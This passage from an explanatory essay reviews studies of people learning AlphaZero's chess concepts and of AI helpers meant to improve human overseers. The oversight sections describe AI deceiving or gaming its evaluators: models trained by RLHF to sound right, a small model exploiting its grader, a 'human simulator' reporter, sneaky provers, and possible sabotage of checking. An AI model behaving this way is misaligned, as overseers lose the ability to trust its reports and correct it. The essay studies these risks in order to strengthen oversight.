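| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the researchers marked a right move as a mistake if the reasoning was wrong.

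In one position, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it is still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

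The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". After seeing a solution, one player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But in the earlier version of the paper, a player also disagreed with one of AlphaZero's moves.

The researchers had trouble saying what the positions for a single concept had in common. They describe the solutions to the bishop puzzle and another puzzle for the same concept as quiet moves that improve a piece and prepare an unconventional long-term sacrifice, but they warn that this description may not capture the whole idea. The players could therefore have learned to find such moves without being able to state a general rule.

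### How much of the gain came from the lesson?

The new positions are the best evidence that the players learned something they could transfer. A player can't solve a position with different pieces on different squares just by remembering that the bishop went to g5. A private code is also unlikely, because the grandmasters had never trained with AlphaZero and had only its moves to learn from.

However, the study had no control group. After a dozen positions in which the natural move was usually wrong, a player might start looking for strange moves, which would raise their score even if they hadn't grasped a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and then taken the same test, which is roughly the comparison used for the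 student networks.

The sample is also very small. The players gained an average of 0.85 positions per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But an error that small is inconsistent with the published counts. If scores rose by at least one position on eight concepts, fell by at least one on two, and had a net gain of 11, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

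Using AlphaZero's choice as the answer key would also deny credit to a player who found a different move of equal strength and give it to one who had picked up AlphaZero's tastes. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) uses a scoring method that avoids this problem. The player continues the puzzle against up to three replies at each turn, and the test follows the reply the player handles worst. A chess engine then evaluates the final position. This credits any plan that works, and a player can't pass by guessing the first move of a plan they don't understand.

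Every test position came from a concept the player had just studied, and the players knew it was a puzzle. In a real game, nobody tells a player that the position calls for an unusual plan. The study didn't test whether players could recognize when an idea applies, which is part of understanding it.

### What a student network can and can't stand in for

The teachability filter saved the grandmasters from studying thousands of useless candidates, but it relies on the assumption that people and networks find the same things learnable. A network learns from prototypes through many small adjustments to its settings. A grandmaster can compare a position with remembered games, ask why the obvious move fails, and put the answer into words. The 97.6% of candidates that the filter removed may therefore include ideas that a grandmaster could grasp from four examples. The filter would also have removed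 ideas that the full AlphaZero can use but its weaker version can't learn from a few examples.

The opposite mistake is to keep concepts that only a network can learn. The student network was an earlier version of its teacher and learned from the teacher's full set of move probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that both conditions helped hidden preferences pass between the language models they studied. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened in AlphaZero, but this student's success is weaker evidence that people can learn a concept than an unrelated network's success would be.

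The layers the researchers searched may add to this problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a different grandmaster-level chess network. Human concepts could be identified with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper ones. It played close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so a network's command of chess can depend heavily on familiar arrangements. If AlphaZero's late layers are similar, a concept from them might be easy for another network to learn yet have no close human equivalent.

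The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, although all 13 had passed the filter. With only four test positions per concept, chance could account for some of this. The study can't measure how often the filter rejected concepts the grandmasters could have learned, because they saw only concepts that had passed.

### Learning from machines outside the chess study

Go players have been learning from programs for longer and under less controlled conditions. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the AlphaGo researcher Lanctot cites a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues which found that creative moves by superhuman programs had improved human play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) tracked the style of professional games from 1980 to 2026 by measuring "tension", meaning how strongly the fate of stones in one area depends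 on what happens in others. Tension rose over the period, toward the level in games between strong programs. A straight-line trend accounted for 64% of the variation between four-year periods.

The rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo defeated a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues note that an earlier generation of Go programs appeared around then, but game records don't show how much of the rise came from those programs rather than from other changes in professional Go. Greater tension also doesn't necessarily mean greater skill, since tension is highest in beginners' games, where it comes from crowded local fights.

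In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a control group, which the chess study lacked. They recruited 1,155 ordinary people online. Each puzzle was a network of nodes joined by links that added or subtracted points, and the player had ten moves. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. A player who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650.

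The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the better strategy by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, replayed that player's moves, and then solved new networks alone.

In nine of the 15 groups that began with machines, human players used the better strategy in every later generation. In the other six, it appeared for a while and then died out. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. In the last generation, whose members could learn only from other people, the groups that had begun with machines still scored about 229 points more per network than the all-human groups. When asked about their approach,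 between 30% and 50% of the people in the later generations of the groups that began with machines wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. These explanations are better evidence of understanding than the scores alone.

This strategy can be stated in one sentence, while the grandmasters' concepts were hard to describe. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of actions. The machines also solved networks without trying to teach, and the learners chose whom to copy.

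Describing a machine's strategy in words might make harder ideas learnable, but the description can also leave out what matters. Cui and colleagues had language models describe a chess engine's plans for 100 puzzles, then gave the descriptions to other language models playing those puzzles. The descriptions improved play, but the engine's raw tree of moves usually improved it more. Naming the relevant concepts, such as "fork", typically helped little, because a player still has to work out which moves achieve them. Cui and colleagues report that the descriptions were useful to human players too, though in all these tests the player could consult the description during the puzzle.

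Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a chess network to a small language model. They had this program explain positions by combining its explanations of the positions that could follow, then trained it on the results. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the 2,730 of the median grandmaster in fast online games. They evaluated its explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, accuracy on puzzles, and coherence as judged by language models, none of which measures whether a reader plays better afterwards.

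An explanation may also need to suit the individual learner. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson, so they can see why a natural alternative fails. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes a language model that tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, then chooses what to explain next. In the bishop puzzle, such a teacher could notice that a player chose e3 immediately, and ask what changes if Black's pawn is on h6.

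## Teaching the people who must judge AI

The researchers could grade the grandmasters' test because they counted AlphaZero's choice as correct. People who supervise AI systems often have no such answer key. For example, a programmer reviewing ten thousand lines of AI-written code may have no independent way to find out whether it contains a subtle fault.

One proposal is to train an AI to teach these overseers. The developer collects questions that have known answers but are hard for the overseer. A helper AI explains, shows evidence or asks questions. The overseer then gives a verdict, and the helper earns a reward only if the verdict is correct. Later, the overseer judges work that has no answer key, and the developer relies on those verdicts, perhaps as the reward for training another AI.

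### Accuracy and approval

The helper gains nothing from the overseer's good opinion. By contrast, developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Suppose an overseer judges 100 of an AI's answers, half of them wrong. With invented numbers, three styles of explanation might have these effects:

| Style of explanation | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Approval | Accuracy of the verdicts |
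|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 20 | 60% | 70% |
| Persuasive | 45 | 35 | 80% | 60% |
| Draws attention to possible errors | 42 | 8 | 50% | 84% |

An AI rewarded for the overseer's accuracy would learn to draw attention to errors, including its own, whereas one rewarded for approval would learn the persuasive style, even though that style makes the overseer a worse judge.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to provide direct evidence that rewarding approval has this effect. The researchers trained models on stand-ins for human approval, then had people check the models' answers under time limits. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often, and people accepted a larger share of the wrong ones.

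The finding now looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the reading task, in which the model answered questions about a story. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained the answer, and the program that assigned rewards did not receive the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

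The critique *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. In a reply printed with its forum version, the original researchers defend withholding the story as a realistic model of people who have no time to read a long source. The original results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but they illustrate what can happen when a judge can't see whether an answer is true, and people overseeing an AI more capable than they are will be in much the same position.

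Approval can work better as a reward if a more capable judge keeps correcting the one who gives it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, which have no answer key. A grader of similar ability gave the rewards, and a much stronger model stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps as the small model learned to write whatever the grader scored highly. At its best, this training achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from using the expert's scores directly as rewards. Repeatedly retraining the grader on fresh feedback from the expert raised this to about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert ratings than direct training needed. But this method requires an expert who can judge the work, and supervisors of a very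 capable AI may not have one.

### Helping people understand what the AI knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is a precursor to the idea of improving the judge. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show. Someone could replace the diamond with a convincing fake. If the AI predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because of the fake, it knows that the real one is gone, and the problem is to make it report this.

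A developer could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using cases that people have labelled. The reporter might learn to report what the AI knows, or it might learn to report what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind of reporter a human simulator. Both kinds give the same answers on every case that people label correctly.

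One of the report's strategies is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world. The assistants would speed up ordinary science by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. People could then recognize tricks that would once have fooled them and label those cases correctly. A reporter that imitated people's old beliefs would get those cases wrong and lose reward. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, and leave open how to train them. One way would be to reward the assistants for the accuracy of the people they help.

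Later proposals on AI-safety forums replace the person with a weaker language model. The weak model drafts an answer, a stronger one comments, and the strong model is rewarded for how much the revision improves the answer. In one version, an even weaker model reads the exchange and tries the problem. If it succeeds, the strong model has probably revealed too much of the answer. This training is cheap, and flattering the weak model earns no reward. But the strong model can still gain by steering the answer toward any mistake that the grader tends to reward.

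A weak model may also be a poor substitute for a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report such a difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A helper that learned what persuades a weak model might have learned little about what leads a person to correct a mistaken judgment.

### Can an AI teach everything it knows?

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own strategy, in which "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings during training, may give an AI knowledge that people could acquire only far less efficiently, even with AI assistants. Their report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second system could be much more expensive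 to train.

A developer with a limited budget would then have people who understand more than before but still less than the AI. A reporter that imitated these better-informed people would pass every test they could devise. If the AI later tampered with the cameras by a method they had not learned, the reporter would still say the diamond was safe.

This argument holds strategies to a high standard, requiring them to work in the worst case and use only slightly more resources than training the AI without any safeguard. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample would fail if groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can, but nobody has shown that they can. The grandmasters may have failed to improve on five of 13 chess concepts because there is a limit to what people can learn, or because the lessons were too short.

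However, an overseer needs only the part of the AI's knowledge that bears on the question, and checking an answer can take less skill than finding it, as with the quadratic equation earlier. A reviewer can confirm that an input crashes a program without knowing how the AI found it. A claim that no input crashes the program is harder to check, because however many inputs the reviewer tries, others remain untested. The counterexample is therefore least damaging when the AI's knowledge produces evidence that a person can check step by step, and most damaging when the AI's conclusion rests on thousands of faint patterns, none of which means much to a person.

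The report also considers bypassing science with a program that searches for the change in people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. People would adopt whatever it found. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people could predict the camera's images without being able to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could recognize the right translation between the new picture and their old one much faster than they could have discovered the new picture, but they have no general method for confirming that a translation is right.

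### Where the answer key ends

Even if the AI can teach what the overseer needs, the reward may not make it do so. Suppose two helpers each train code reviewers on 1,000 short programs whose bugs the developer knows. One teaches the reviewers to try extreme inputs and trace each variable. The other writes confident explanations when a program is correct and hesitant ones when it isn't, and the reviewers learn to judge programs by the tone. Both groups reach 90% accuracy, so both helpers earn the same reward.

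The developer then gives the reviewers a large program with no answer key. The first group has a method, though it may not be enough for a program that large. The second group can only repeat the helper's opinion. This does no harm while the helper is right, but these reviewers no longer provide an independent check.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about a similar ambiguity. They concern an AI that answers questions and earns a reward when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. An honest AI gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the one the evaluator considers most probable.

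If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the training may produce either an honest AI or a simulator. In the researchers' example, an AI labels code as correct or faulty. An engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss the faults in more devious ones. Predicting the truth therefore earns the same reward as predicting the engineer's label until the AI is given those more devious programs.

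The second theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not that this is likely. It also assumes that the training procedure doesn't favor any AI over others that do equally well. Real procedures may favor some, such as those with simpler solutions, and this could help or hurt. The theorems concern an AI that gives the answers itself, but rewarding an AI for its overseer's accuracy has the same weakness, because two helpers get the same reward if their students do equally well on every question with an answer key.

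A developer can narrow the gap with sandwiching, which uses questions that experts can answer but the overseers can't. The overseers work without seeing the experts' answers, which the developer then uses to check how well they did. If the helper trains on some subjects and the test covers others, an overseer who only follows the helper's tone should do badly without the helper. Sandwiching still can't measure how well overseers do on questions that the experts can't answer either.

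Any remaining errors could spread if the overseers' verdicts are used to reward another AI. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In many runs, another language model decided which answers were correct.

The judge's knowledge of individual answers had little effect on new questions. Even when the judge knew the answers, training corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. But the judge's doubts about a whole kind of question did affect new questions of that kind. Twelve of one model's correct training answers named capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When the researchers had a grader accept all twelve, the model refused 5% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before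 training. When the grader rejected all twelve, the model refused 90%. Models trained by strict judges still named most of the capitals when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", so the model had not forgotten them.

Those twelve answers came from a set of 750 training questions, so an overseer could misjudge all of them and lose only 1.6 points of accuracy. A helper rewarded for average accuracy would gain little by correcting a consistent mistake about a rare kind of case. Combining judges doesn't necessarily help. A majority vote of five language models caused much the same loss because the models shared the same doubt. Nobody has tested whether human judges' doubts spread in this way.

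### When the student judges the teacher's own work

An overseer may also have to judge the helper's own answers. If the helper is right 95% of the time, an overseer who accepts everything is also right 95% of the time. Rewarding the helper for the overseer's accuracy then favours blind trust almost as much as rewarding it for approval would. The helper can also raise the overseer's accuracy by giving only easy answers. To prevent this, the developer can make half of the answers wrong, so that accepting everything scores 50%.

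Prover-verifier games train on such a mixture. One model, the prover, argues for a correct answer when it plays an honest role and for a wrong answer when it plays a sneaky one. A weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell the two apart. The aim is for the verifier to accept every correct solution the honest prover writes and reject every argument for a wrong answer. As the verifier learns the sneaky prover's tricks, the honest prover gets more reward for writing solutions in which such tricks couldn't be hidden.

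Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics in 2024. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But the prover solved only 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the tax by training a solver only to find correct answers, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their method also uses known answers during training, so it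 has the same gap as other rewards for accuracy.

This training makes the AI's work easier to judge, but it may not teach the person who checks it anything. It may be enough for supervising that AI, but it offers less protection against a different AI whose developer did not train it to be checkable.

### Do assisted judges do better?

Experiments on people with AI assistance have had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could consult a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have done better to accept all the model's original answers, which were right 75% of the time.

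Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. They were also harder to persuade when the model was right, which was most of the time.

A more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 found that people talking with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, and it involves no skill at catching the model's mistakes.

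The form of the help matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking AI correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but people did better on the 280 where it was least confident, so the researchers tried different kinds of assistance on those 280.

When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident, and otherwise used a majority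 vote of people with evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI alone.

Two other experiments found benefits. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate between AIs. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser and helped people with sceptical views about as much as those with mainstream ones. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study with 204 participants, people reviewed court filings faster and more accurately with an assistant that cited the exact passages. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes.

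Debate did not help in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where people saw two opposing AI arguments about each sentence. That experiment and the court study suggest that people judge better when they can check the evidence themselves. But Recchia's and Jain's teams did not train their assistants on the accuracy of the people they helped. The closest test of the proposal remains Shu and colleagues' program, which learned from people's decisions and helped them recognize AI writing while they could see its explanations.

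### After the assistant is gone

Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of people again, after many had gained practice. Without help, they judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and people were less accurate when shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when working alone.

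So people can become better fact-checkers, but the experiment doesn't show that the AI taught them. Some had practised with assistance and some without, but the researchers did not compare how the two groups later worked unaided. Practice or changes in who took part could explain the improvement. As in the tutoring trials, success with help available is weak evidence of what people can do without it.

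A supporter could reply, as with students, that overseers will always have AI to help them. Whether that is enough depends on why people are involved. Jain and colleagues give several reasons, including that people may notice mistakes an AI misses and that they are the authority on what they want. AI help can serve both purposes without teaching people a lasting skill. But the researchers also warn that an advanced AI might deliberately sabotage the checking. An overseer who can't judge anything without that AI would have trouble noticing the sabotage.

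To test the proposal directly, researchers could train one helper to improve overseers' accuracy and another to win their approval, and randomly assign people to each. A third group would practise with the answers but no helper. Weeks later, everyone would judge new AI work alone, in subjects the lessons had not covered. Experts would have hidden errors in half of this work. If the people taught by the first helper caught more of the errors than the other groups, its training would have led it to teach a skill they could use without it. If they did better only while the helper was present, it would mainly have been supplying verdicts. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison by early December 2026.
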